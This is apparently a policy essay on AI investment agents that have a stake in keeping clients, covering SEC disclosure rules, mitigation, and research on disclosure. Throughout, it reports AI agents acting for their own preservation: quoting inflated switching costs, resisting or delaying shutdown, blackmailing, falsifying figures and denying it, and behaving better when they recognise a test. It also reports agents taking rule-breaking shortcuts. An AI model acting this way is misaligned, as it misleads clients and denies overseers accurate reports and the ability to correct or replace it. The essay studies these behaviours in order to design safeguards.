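The experiment shows that an agent in a financial job can produce false figures that happen to protect its position, and can deny doing so afterwards. An investment client could face a similar danger, on top of the cost of switching advisers. People often decide whether to leave an adviser by looking at its returns, so an agent that both manages the account and reports on its performance could discourage a client from leaving by reporting false returns, without discussing the alternatives.

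Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 written dilemmas, each between an ethical choice and one that would preserve the model. They asked for one choice to show the user and another that reflected the model's "true inner thoughts". GPT-5-Chat chose self-preservation in 0.9% of the choices it showed the user and in 92.7% of the supposedly hidden ones. This is rather weak evidence of what the model would do, because language models readily write fiction when asked for a secret opinion that differs from their public one.

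### Lower rates in ordinary work

The most extreme results have come from dramatic scenarios. Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" placed models in a fictional company that planned to replace them, and some resorted to blackmail. Zhang and colleagues cite the study's finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the samples in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in an evaluation. Other researchers have since found that some models will also protect another AI agent they have been told to shut down.

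Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid dramatic scenarios in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget was about to run out. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which broke the rules in most versions of the task. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

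Adding a threat to the agent's existence made almost no difference. It lowered the rate of shortcuts by half a percentage point, whereas a survival motive should raise it. Blocking the official procedure had a large effect. The agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when they could finish the job properly and in 37 of 210 when they couldn't. In these tasks they broke rules mostly to get the work done. Only some of the shortcuts would have kept the agent or its machine running, so the 5.1% is not a rate of self-preservation and isn't directly comparable with SurvAIval's 26.4%.

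The studies still disagree about whether threats to the agent matter. Hopman and colleagues (2026) looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that conflicts with what users or developers want. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that Hopman's team found low rates of scheming under realistic conditions, and that prompts encouraging the agent to act on its own initiative could change those rates considerably. According to Zhang and colleagues, removing a threat of deletion nearly eliminated the scheming by one model given one such prompt.

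One possible explanation is that a threat matters more when the agent's own decision would carry it out. In SurvAIval the agent decides whether to shut itself down or give something up, whereas in the workplace tasks the threat is mostly background to a different job. If so, an investment agent might work honestly for years, pass every routine check on its trades and recommendations, and become unreliable only when the client asks about leaving.

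### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested a deployed financial agent managing a real client's assets on a real decision to switch. Some of the role-reversal scenarios involve financial analysis, but they compare test scores rather than fees. The agent that falsified profits kept the books of an invented company. Biyani and colleagues came closest to real use, but they replayed recordings of software developers' work and asked the agent to stop rather than hand over to a competitor.

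The $300,000 account resembles the conditions in which Migliarini and colleagues found the most bias, since the two services are equally good and it is easy to argue that the move isn't worth the trouble. But their models only had to recommend keeping or switching, not estimate the cost of switching, so even a rate of 55% doesn't show whether an agent that favours itself would tell the client that leaving costs $150 or $1,000. At $150, the client would still recover the cost in six months and would probably switch.

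## Disclosure: telling the client about the stake

A deployer that finds a bias it can't train out of its agent could tell clients about it and let them decide. In the $300,000 example, a client who knows that the agent overstates the cost of leaving can ignore its figure or get a second estimate. She might also reasonably stay. A human adviser who charges 1% would cost her $3,000 a year and the agent costs $750, so the agent can still be good value even if it is unreliable on one question. A regulator who banned the agent would take that choice away from her.

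Disclosure also takes little work. The firm has to run some tests and write a few sentences, but it doesn't have to redesign the product, and nobody has to settle whether software can have interests. The SEC expects another benefit, since an adviser who has to reveal a conflict may remove it rather than risk losing the client.

### What "full and fair" requires

Under the 2019 interpretation, a disclosure is full and fair if it is specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. Telling clients only that the adviser has "conflicts" is not enough.

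The SEC considers it inadequate for an adviser to say it "may" have a conflict when the conflict already exists. It brought a case against the Robare Group, an adviser that said it might receive a certain kind of compensation when it already had an arrangement to receive it. Advisers also can't use "may" to introduce a list of every conceivable conflict that obscures the actual ones. They can use it for a conflict that doesn't exist yet but might reasonably arise.

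A deployer that has never tested its agent could say with some honesty that the agent "may" be biased, but it could not say so after tests found a bias. This gives firms an awkward reason not to test. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the SEC quotes, reduces the advantage of not testing, because valid consent depends on the adviser disclosing what it has reason to know as well as what it knows.

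Consent can be explicit or implicit. A client who receives the disclosure and then signs up, or keeps using the service, may have consented. The adviser doesn't have to check that each client understood, but it can't rely on consent if it knew, or should have known, that the client didn't understand. That exception could be more important for AI agents because chat logs give the firm a record of misunderstandings, such as a client typing "so the $1,000 is an official fee?"

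What a firm must explain also depends on the client. A pension fund's staff could probably use a table of error rates for each version of the model, while a retail client may need one example in dollars. The SEC accepts that some conflicts are hard to describe to retail clients both specifically and clearly. An adviser that can't explain a conflict well enough for the client to consent should eliminate the conflict, or reduce it until the adviser can. An agent's stake could easily be such a conflict, since a firm might know that its agent favours staying but not how strongly, or in which conversations.

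Consent keeps the conflict itself from being a breach of the adviser's duty, but the adviser must still act in the client's best interest. A firm that knows a particular $1,000 estimate is false can't defend it by pointing to a warning.

### Consenting once or each time

Advisers make most of their disclosures in Form ADV, the form they use to register. The client must receive Part 2A, a brochure, before or when signing the contract, and retail clients also get a short relationship summary. This timing suits fee disclosures but not a warning that the agent gives unreliable answers about leaving, because the client may not ask about leaving for years.

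Section 206(3) of the Advisers Act sets a stricter rule for an adviser that uses its own account to buy a security from a client or sell one to them. Before the transaction is complete, the adviser must tell the client in writing that it is trading for itself and get the client's consent to that transaction. General consent in a brochure is not enough. In such a trade, the adviser and the client have opposing interests in the price.

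A client who asks an incumbent agent about leaving is in a similar position, although section 206(3) doesn't apply because the adviser isn't trading with her. A comparable rule would require the firm to show its warning whenever a client raised the subject, before the agent answered. Software can do this at almost no cost, and most clients would see the warning too rarely to start ignoring it.

The rule would work less well for an agent with authority to move the account. If the agent calculates that switching isn't worthwhile and does nothing, there is no transaction for the client to consent to, so the firm would have to send the warning with a report of the calculation.

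### Advisers who exaggerated more after disclosure

Disclosure helps only if clients can use it, and the best-known experiment on this had discouraging results. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argued that disclosure can make advice more biased while listeners correct too little for the bias. In the experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimate.

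Estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars, which held $18.16 on average, and always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more for accuracy, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Half of this second group had their incentive disclosed in large type just below their advice.

| Average | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Rewarded for high estimates, not disclosed | Rewarded for high estimates, disclosed |
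|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00, but estimators discounted them by only about $2.50 more. The estimators' average of $18.14 was close to the coins' actual value partly by luck, because people tended to undervalue the coins. Individual estimates varied more widely, so the typical error grew. Estimators earned less with disclosure and advisers earned more, though these differences fell just short of statistical significance.

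Cain suggests two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, and they may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect the client to discount their advice.

An AI agent presumably has no guilt to relieve, but the second effect doesn't require feelings. Suppose a firm adds a disclosure, more clients leave, and the firm then tries several sets of instructions for the agent and keeps the set that retains the most clients. That set may be the one that leads the agent to argue hardest against the disclosure. The firm can check for this by running the same test accounts with and without the disclosure in the agent's instructions.

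Estimators' failure to correct enough is more likely to carry over, because it depends on the person who hears the number. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone who wanted an artificially high or low answer. Others read only that the source "may have been trying" to influence them. Neither warning significantly reduced the figure's effect on their answers. A client who has seen $1,000 may similarly think $600 is a cautious correction when the true cost is $100.

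### Pressure to follow advice

A client can also distrust advice and follow it anyway. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain let people choose between two prize lotteries after hearing from an adviser. In a pilot test, 98% preferred the first lottery. Advisers with a conflict got a prize draw of their own only if the other person picked the second, worse lottery. Without disclosure, 42% picked it. When advisers had to disclose their interest, 76% did, although the people choosing could see both lists of prizes. With more valuable prizes, the figures were 30% and 75%.

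People who heard an adviser disclose a conflict of interest trusted the advice less, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) found that people also feel pressure because they worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation. This happened with both financial and non-financial conflicts.

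None of these experiments used a software adviser, and clients may feel less need to be polite to a chat window. Sah and colleagues found that the pressure to follow advice fell when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A client who reads an agent's answer alone at home can usually do both, so this problem is probably smaller for AI agents than for human advisers.

### When disclosure improved advice

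Disclosure worked better when advisers could decline the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, and advised people who could see only a small corner of it. When advisers could not avoid an incentive to push estimates up, disclosure again backfired, and 67% gave biased advice, compared with 33% without disclosure.

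In the next experiment, advisers could choose between an incentive that created a conflict of interest and one that rewarded accuracy. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted incentive, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose their choice. With disclosure, fewer advisers exaggerated by at least 100 dots (8% versus 27% without it) and more listeners got the answer right (35% versus 14%).

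An agent can't refuse its stake, but a deployer can choose a different model. Models differed widely in the role-reversal test, so the choice could matter a good deal. If deployers had to publish their agents' results, some might switch models or pay for retraining to avoid reporting a bad one. This would help even clients who never read the disclosure. But it depends on somebody comparing the results, because the firm also profits when inflated estimates keep its clients.

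The effect of disclosure also seems to depend on the setting. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was self-interest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are more sceptical, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An agent may be biased without lying in the ordinary sense, and it may give a plausible explanation about taxes for its $1,000 estimate.

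### Warnings about chatbots

Three experiments from 2026 tested disclosure with AI chatbots. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) is the closest to investment advice. Investors chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index, and the fees made one fund better whatever the market did. Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund, compared with 34.4% when a neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse one.

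Another group was told that the chatbot came from a bank and that the bank would receive a bonus depending on their choice. This disclosure made no real difference, with 35.2% choosing the better fund. But it didn't state the size of the bonus or which fund would trigger it, so investors knew there was a conflict without knowing which way to correct for it. The interpretation requires specific disclosure to prevent this problem.

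Disclosing only the direction of the bias may not be enough, though. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue, and 61.2% picked a promoted book. With a warning in advance and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, 55.5% did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But these readers may not have minded getting a sponsored book, while an investor has a clear reason to mind an inflated cost.

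*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a fuller warning. In the study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Opinions moved by 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its aim.

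The fuller warning roughly halved the effect, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the warning caused the reduction. A deployer that wrote "remind clients what they would lose by leaving" into its agent's instructions could disclose that sentence. If the bias comes from training, there may be no instruction to disclose, and the closest substitute is a test result.

### A two-sentence warning for the $300,000 account

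Suppose the deployer's tests found that, among accounts with a true switching cost of $100, the agent quoted $1,000 in 55% of cases. It could show this message whenever a client asked about leaving:

> This agent often overstates the cost of leaving. In our latest tests, it quoted $1,000 in 55 of 100 cases where the true cost was $100. Before you decide, you can check its figure with the service you are thinking of joining.

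The first sentence meets the SEC's standards fairly well. It avoids "may", identifies the advice affected, and gives the direction and size of the error. It doesn't mention that the firm earns $750 a year if the client stays, so the firm would have to disclose that too.

The second sentence is poor advice because the new service has the opposite incentive. The problem could be worse if that service also uses an AI agent, since models in the role-reversal test often dismissed switching costs when they played the successor. It would be better to send the client to the broker that holds the account, which can confirm its transfer fee and supply the purchase prices needed to work out any tax.

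The client learns more from the number in the first sentence than from a general warning. Suppose leaving really costs $100 for 80 of every 100 clients and $1,000 for the other 20, who would owe tax. The agent quotes $1,000 to all 20 of those who would owe tax and to some of the other 80.

| How often the agent inflates a $100 cost | Clients wrongly quoted $1,000 | Clients correctly quoted $1,000 | Chance that a $1,000 quote is wrong |
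|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| 25% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 55% | 44 | 20 | 69% |

The statement "This agent tends to favour staying" would be true in every row. But a client who knows that the rate is 5% might reasonably accept the figure, while one who knows it is 55% should get another estimate. The firm could do this arithmetic for clients and print the last column if it knew roughly how many of them face high costs.

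Even with the last column, a client can't tell which group she is in. At the 55% rate, the average true cost for people with a $1,000 quote is about $381, which nobody in the example would pay. A client who used the average would expect to recover the cost in about 15 months, when it would really take either 4 or 40. The warning gives her a reason to check the figure, but she can't use it to correct the figure.

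A measured rate also goes out of date. GPT-5.2 favoured itself about three times as often as GPT-5.1 in the role-reversal test, so a deployer that changed models without repeating its tests could publish a number that was far too low. The deployer would also need to test the actual product, not rely on a published score for the underlying model.

### Who should give the warning

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that a conversational agent acting as a fiduciary should disclose conflicts itself, and could decline to answer if a conflict is serious enough. The agent can give the warning at the right time because it knows when the client has asked about leaving. But the agent could also explain the warning away, perhaps by adding that the tests used simpler accounts and that this client's $1,000 figure is accurate.

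The deployer can avoid this by displaying fixed text outside the conversation. In their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put the disclosure on the survey page, and the chatbot had no information about who had seen it. The Advisers Act places the duty to disclose on the firm anyway.

The deployer still has a reason to choose easy tests and gentle wording. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a disclosure is only as good as what the deployer reports, and conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An outside tester has less to gain from a flattering result. In one of the lottery experiments by Sah and colleagues, 75% of people chose the worse lottery when the adviser disclosed the conflict, and 53% did when the experimenters disclosed it. This probably overstates the benefit of a public test report, because the advisers in the second group didn't know the experimenters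 had disclosed the conflict.

An outside tester would need access to the product clients use, including its current instructions, and notice of each change. It would probably work best for the tester to measure the bias and the deployer to show the result when a client asks about leaving. The Stanford policy brief on loyalty pairs disclosure with a rule against harmful steering.

### Whether an agent can report its own bias

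It would be simpler for the client to ask the agent, "Are you biased towards keeping me?" A human adviser would have at least some idea of the answer, but language models appear to have little. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including lying under pressure and giving in to a user who pushes back, and then compared the predictions with what the models did.

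The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so they seemed to draw on general knowledge of AI systems rather than knowledge of themselves. The largest models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

The errors also tended to flatter the models. Their estimates of their own rates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for a generic agent. A client therefore learns almost nothing when an agent tells her it has no bias towards staying. Records of past behaviour are more useful, but a separate model made better predictions from them than the model they described. When models saw their own past results, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour,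 compared with 0.28 for a separate model that read the same results.

Reading the agent's reasoning is not a reliable substitute for disclosure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research on introspection, including experiments that planted hints about the answer in a question. Models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. An agent's stake could likewise influence its answer without appearing in its explanation. An agent's promises are also unreliable, since agents' statements matched their actions in only 43% of SurvAIval's self-preservation cases.

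The review calls the overall evidence mixed, but some recent results are more encouraging. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to predict how they would behave if their circumstances changed. The models' behaviour drifted during training, and their self-descriptions matched the new behaviour better than the fixed answers they were trained on did. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record could improve its self-predictions, but the training also changed the model's behaviour, and the improvement didn't transfer broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

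An agent's self-report may be accurate for the wrong reason. An agent might report a bias towards staying only because its training data included articles about AI self-preservation, in which case it would keep reporting the bias after its developer had fixed it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing for this by checking whether the same internal mechanism drives both the behaviour and the report. In its experiments, models learned a behaviour well before they could describe it faithfully. A developer could run this check, but a deployer that reaches the model only through another company's servers generally can't, because it can't see the model's internal activity.

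Until such checks are routine, the firm has reason to test an agent that admits bias, and an agent's denial doesn't justify skipping the test. If a client asks whether the agent wants to keep her as a client, the deployer could have the agent reply with its latest test result instead of an opinion about itself.

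## Mitigation: weakening the stake or its effect

A client who has read a good warning still receives the $1,000 estimate and has to decide what to do about it. Mitigation aims to make such estimates rarer or to catch them before she sees them. Advisers mostly need to mitigate a conflict when they can't disclose it well enough for clients to consent to it, but brokers have a more explicit duty to mitigate.

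### What brokers must mitigate

The SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest on June 5, 2019, according to its compliance guide for small firms, *Regulation Best Interest* (2019). The rule requires brokers to have written policies for dealing with conflicts in their recommendations to retail customers, with different requirements for different kinds of conflict.

| Conflict | What the broker's policies must do |
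|---|---|
| Any conflict associated with a recommendation | Disclose or eliminate it |
| Incentives for individual staff | Mitigate them |
| A restricted menu of products | Disclose the restriction and keep it from putting the broker's interests first |
| Contests, quotas, bonuses and non-cash rewards for selling particular securities within a limited period | Eliminate them |

A brokerage can therefore often keep an incentive that affects only the firm if it tells the customer, but it has to weaken one that pushes the individual who gives the advice. *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, notes that the duty to weaken incentives covers only those that the brokerage's business controls or that are associated with it.

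The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* (2022), which presents staff views without legal force, lists rewards for client retention among the common sources of conflict. Suppose a broker pays its staff $500 whenever a client who was thinking of leaving stays. It could weaken or remove the incentive by cutting the bonus to $50 or paying the same amount whatever the client decides. It could also keep the bonus and have a supervisor review what staff told the clients who stayed, to catch the incentive's effects. Firms can use both approaches with AI agents.

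The duty to mitigate doesn't quite fit an agent, because it concerns incentives for natural persons who work for the broker. A broker that replaced its sales staff with an agent would have no staff incentives left to mitigate, even if the agent pressed customers harder to stay than the staff had. The broker would still need a reasonable basis for believing each recommendation was in the customer's best interest, but it would no longer have a specific duty to find and weaken whatever was biasing the advice.

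### The 2023 proposal

The SEC's proposed rule *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (July 2023) would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate some conflicts arising from their use of the technology, or neutralize their effect, rather than only disclose them.

The proposal covered any model, algorithm or similar method that predicts or guides investment-related behaviour or outcomes, from large language models to a spreadsheet that recommends how to divide money between shares and bonds. It excluded web pages that only show an account balance and chatbots that only reset passwords. The rule would have applied whenever a firm used such technology to communicate with an investor, and when an adviser used it to trade in a client's account without speaking to the client. It would therefore have covered both advisory agents and agents with discretionary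 authority.

A firm would have had to take three steps:

1. Evaluate each use of the technology for conflicts, with tests before launch, before any material change and periodically afterwards.
2. Determine whether a conflict put the interests of the firm or its staff ahead of investors' interests.
3. Promptly eliminate any conflict that did, or neutralize its effect.

Firms could choose their own tests. For simple tools, they might only need to check whether a formula gave weight to the firm's revenue. For complex ones, the SEC suggested A/B testing, which compares a tool's output with and without a factor that involves the firm's interests. Suppose an agent's instructions include "remind clients what they would lose by leaving". The firm could test the agent on 300 invented accounts, each with a true switching cost of $100, first with that sentence and then without it. If the agent's average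 estimate of the switching cost fell from $400 to $130, the sentence would account for most of the error. Deleting it would eliminate that conflict. The firm might instead keep the sentence and neutralize its effect by correcting every estimate before the client saw it.

The proposal mentioned an enforcement case against Charles Schwab. The SEC had alleged that Schwab's "no fee" automated portfolios held preset amounts of cash to guarantee revenue for an affiliate, while Schwab told clients that a disciplined investment method determined the portfolios.

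For models too complex to inspect, the SEC suggested building in features that explain how the model reached an answer. This now looks like weak advice for language models, whose explanations often don't reflect what produced the answer. A/B testing works better because it compares the answers themselves.

### Objections and withdrawal

Critics mainly attacked the proposal's breadth. SEC Commissioner Uyeda (2023) thought the standard was so vague that it might cover even an abacus, and that firms would have to document at length why harmless calculators posed no conflict. InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry* reported a joint letter from trade groups and the argument that the rule would push firms from brokerage towards advisory services, which could hurt small investors because almost all of them get their advice through brokers. Robinhood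 had told the SEC in 2021 that investors can handle conflicts when firms disclose them adequately.

The SEC had asked for comments on narrower versions, such as limiting the rule to AI and predictive analytics or to technology that gives investment advice. It also considered exempting models that use large datasets from the evaluation and testing steps if the firm had no reason to believe the data favoured the firm's interests. That exemption would have benefited deployers of language models, because a deployer that had never looked for a bias would usually have no reason to believe there was one.

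The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Its notice, also titled *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), says that the SEC does not intend to issue a final rule and would need to issue a new proposal to pursue one. In the same notice, the SEC withdrew a proposal on outsourcing that would in some cases have required advisers to get reasonable assurances from outside suppliers. Advisers still have fiduciary duties, but a deployer that licenses a model faces neither of these more specific requirements to check it.

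### Whether the rule would have reached an agent's stake

Under the proposed rule, an adviser had a conflict if it used technology that "takes into consideration an interest of the investment adviser" or of a natural person associated with the adviser. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, similarly said in his *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that a conflict arises when a firm's software optimizes for the firm's interests as well as the investor's. An AI agent is neither the adviser nor a natural person, so the rule's definition, read literally, doesn't cover an agent that favours its own continuation and gives no weight to the firm's revenue.

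The SEC might still have applied the rule to the $1,000 estimate, because the proposal treated some accidental errors as conflicts. In one of its examples, an algorithm uses current, lower costs for the firm's own investments and outdated, higher costs for identical investments from other firms. The SEC considered this a conflict whether or not the firm intended to favour itself. An agent that overstates the cost of leaving similarly favours the firm, which keeps its $750 a year. This could be a conflict even if the agent never considered the $750, because the algorithm in the SEC's example didn't consider revenue either.

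That argument fails when an old model talks a client out of switching to the same firm's cheaper new model. The error benefits nobody at the firm, so the rule would not have covered it.

The proposal also exempted conflicts that exist solely because an adviser wants to open a new account. This exemption might have covered a successor that understated the cost of joining, but it would not have covered an incumbent that overstated the cost of leaving.

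A future rule could cover both agents by testing whether the technology's answer changes with its own position, regardless of who benefits. It would also need to be narrower than the 2023 proposal in other respects to avoid the same objection about calculators.

### Lowering what the agent loses

According to the bulletin, a pay scheme raises more concern when the reward for meeting a target is larger or the consequence of missing it is harsher. Agents seem to respond to consequences too. In the SurvAIval experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 12 scenarios that combined eight pressures towards self-preservation and lowered one pressure at a time. With all eight in place, agents blocked the outcome the human needed in 24% of episodes.

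| Change to the scenario | Change in blocked outcomes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The agent faces restriction instead of permanent deletion | −12 |
| The work can continue reliably without the agent | −8 |
| The step happens unless the agent blocks it | −8 |
| The human directs the agent's first steps | −7 |
| The human puts the people at risk first | −7 |
| The consequences sound like a disaster | −6 |
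| A better successor is already licensed | −5 (not significant) |
| An outside reviewer will receive the full log | −4 (not significant) |

Replacing deletion with restriction had the largest effect, halving the average rate to 12%. Under restriction, the agent kept its configuration and data and continued to run in a limited mode. The effect varied widely between models. The change lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's rate by 39 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate barely changed whichever pressure the researchers reduced.

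When an investment client leaves, the agent usually loses much less than it would by being deleted, because the same model keeps serving other clients. A deployer could truthfully tell the agent this in its instructions, at no cost. The agent does lose the client's account and perhaps its memory of her, so the deployer could also archive that memory if she agrees.

When a deployer retires a model, the developer decides what happens to it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and cited models' shutdown-avoiding behaviour as one reason. SurvAIval supports this policy only indirectly, because its agents kept running in a restricted mode. A preserved model may instead sit in storage, which might not reassure a model that cares about remaining in use.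 A deployer that relies on several developers also can't promise preservation on behalf of all of them.

Lowering the consequences for the agent did not help with agents that resisted for the sake of the task, but a reliable fallback did. In the original scenarios, the fallback had about a 30% chance of covering the work. When the work was certain to continue, for example through a rehearsed manual routine, agents cited the task about half as often. If the incumbent is spreading a client's share sales over three years, the deployer could send the plan and the purchase prices to the successor and tell the incumbent that it has done so.

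### Telling the agent to accept replacement

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, and Migliarini and colleagues tested several in their role-reversal experiment. The table shows how often three models favoured themselves in both roles. The two Qwen models share a base, but only the Thinking version reasons at length before answering.

| Added instruction or information | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | gpt-oss-20b |
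|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% | 54.8% |
| Be honest, helpful and harmless | 77.4% | 35.3% | 48.9% |
| A competing model is answering the same question | 81.4% | 38.9% | 60.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% | 36.5% |
| Put the company's benefit above your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% | 38.2% |
| Willingly accept replacement by a superior model | 32.1% | 3.2% | 12.2% |

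A general appeal to good behaviour had little effect. Directly instructing a model to accept replacement and not resist it worked best, but even then Qwen3-30B-Instruct favoured itself in 32.1% of scenarios.

The results for that instruction are also inflated. The replacement had the higher average score in every scenario, so telling the model to accept a superior replacement came close to telling it the right answer. A client who asks whether to leave usually doesn't know which service is better. An agent that followed the instruction too readily might send her to a worse one, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have done when it accepted weaker challengers.

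Asking the model to put the company's benefit first is closer to what a fiduciary owes a client, and it doesn't assume that the successor is better. This instruction lowered the rates by 6 to 28 percentage points, but the models still favoured themselves in 27% to 48% of scenarios. Deployers should probably use an instruction like this, since it takes little effort to add, but they can't rely on it.

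Describing the successor as a version of the same model also helped, but a deployer could honestly do so only for some upgrades, and not when the client is considering a competitor's model. Migliarini and colleagues warn that this framing could make a model appear safe without changing the underlying tendency.

### Giving the agent more time to think

Longer reasoning substantially reduced the bias in some models. The self-preservation rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% on its low reasoning setting to 54.8% on medium and 37.9% on high. Qwen3-8B favoured itself in 85.6% of scenarios with reasoning switched off and 41.6% with it on. Working through the problem first may help a model separate the comparison of scores from its assigned role.

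But this doesn't hold for every model. The version of DeepSeek-V3.2 built for extended reasoning had a rate of 44.2%, slightly above the ordinary version's 39.9%. A model can also use the extra reasoning to build a better case for itself, as the incumbent did when it planned to cite integration costs nobody had mentioned.

An agent may be less likely to act on its stake if its reasoning dismisses survival as a reason. Zhang and colleagues could read the reasoning of three models. Depending on the model, 14% to 20% of episodes showed self-preservation when the reasoning mentioned the agent's survival and dismissed it, compared with 59% to 73% when it mentioned survival without dismissing it. This is only a correlation, and a model that was going to comply anyway may be more likely to write such a dismissal. Still, a deployer could ask its agent to check, before estimating a switching cost,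 whether it would give the same figure to a client who was joining.

### Making the switch happen by default

In the original SurvAIval scenarios, the agent had to carry out the step that would remove or restrict it. Most agents that resisted agreed to the step and then put it off, rather than refusing. The step did not happen in 82% of self-preservation cases. Zhang and colleagues also tried the reverse, in which the step was already scheduled and would go ahead unless the agent interfered.

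When the step was scheduled, agents showed self-preservation slightly more often (35% of episodes, up from 30%), but they prevented the step in fewer than half of those cases and mostly objected openly. This is a clear improvement for the client, because she can answer an objection, while a delay she doesn't know about costs her $25 a month.

Some agents cancelled the scheduled step, so Zhang and colleagues recommend logging interventions and making them reversible. A deployer could go further and give the agent no tool for cancelling a transfer.

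A default switch can also harm the client. If moving her account requires selling shares, she may owe tax that she can't recover by moving back. A default switch therefore suits accounts that can move without a taxable sale, and the client should confirm any other move.

### Testing the agent before clients use it

A firm needs a way to tell whether any of these measures has worked on its own product. It could run the role-reversal test on invented accounts as a routine compliance check, much like the tests in the SEC's withdrawn proposal.

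Even a well-designed test can miss the bias. If none of 300 accounts shows it, the true rate could still be about 1%. A low rate may also mean that the model misinterpreted the question. Migliarini and colleagues found that some small models treated the decision as a choice between two outside systems, when one of the two was supposed to be the model itself. Heavy compression of Llama-3.1-8B, which makes a model cheaper to run but less precise, cut its rate from 66% to 42%, but that is a poor reason to give clients a less precise model.

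Some models may behave better because they recognise a test. Telling Qwen3-30B-Thinking that it was in an evaluation lowered its rate from 33.2% to 19.7%, although its results varied a lot between runs. In a Llama-based model from Nvidia, strengthening the internal signal associated with noticing a test cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. In at least 95% of SurvAIval episodes, two models remarked in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, but they still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of episodes. Recognising a test therefore doesn't eliminate the problem, but it could make the results look better than behaviour in real use. A deployer can reduce this risk by writing test questions that look like real ones, with holdings, typing errors and a few unrelated requests.

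Training to the test is harder to detect. A developer could reward its model for giving the same answer in both roles until the self-preservation rate reached zero. The model might learn to be fair, or only to be consistent when a question resembled the test. In the second case, it could quote $1,000 again when a client wrote "my sister pays less somewhere else, should I bother?" Migliarini and colleagues say that nobody should use their benchmark as a training objective, because lowering the score this way would hide the misaligned behaviour without removing its cause. Some test accounts should therefore be kept from the developer, and an outside tester should write new ones regularly.

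Deployers can't justify skipping such tests on the grounds that few competitors run them. In the SEC staff's view, industry practice alone doesn't determine whether a firm's mitigation is sufficient, and firms should periodically test whether their measures still work.

### Checking what the agent tells clients

Tests before release can't cover every conversation, so the deployer also needs to check live answers. A log of tool calls won't be enough, since most slanted recommendations don't appear in it. In SurvAIval, telling agents that an outside reviewer would receive the full log had no significant effect on how often they blocked the outcome. Since the prospect of review may not deter errors, reviewers have to find them.

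A switching cost is fairly easy to check, because ordinary software can add the broker's transfer fee to the tax due on any holdings the client would have to sell, using the purchase prices already on file. If the agent's estimate is more than, say, $50 above this total, the system can withhold the agent's answer and show the client the calculation instead. The deployer should write this software separately and give the agent no way to change its inputs.

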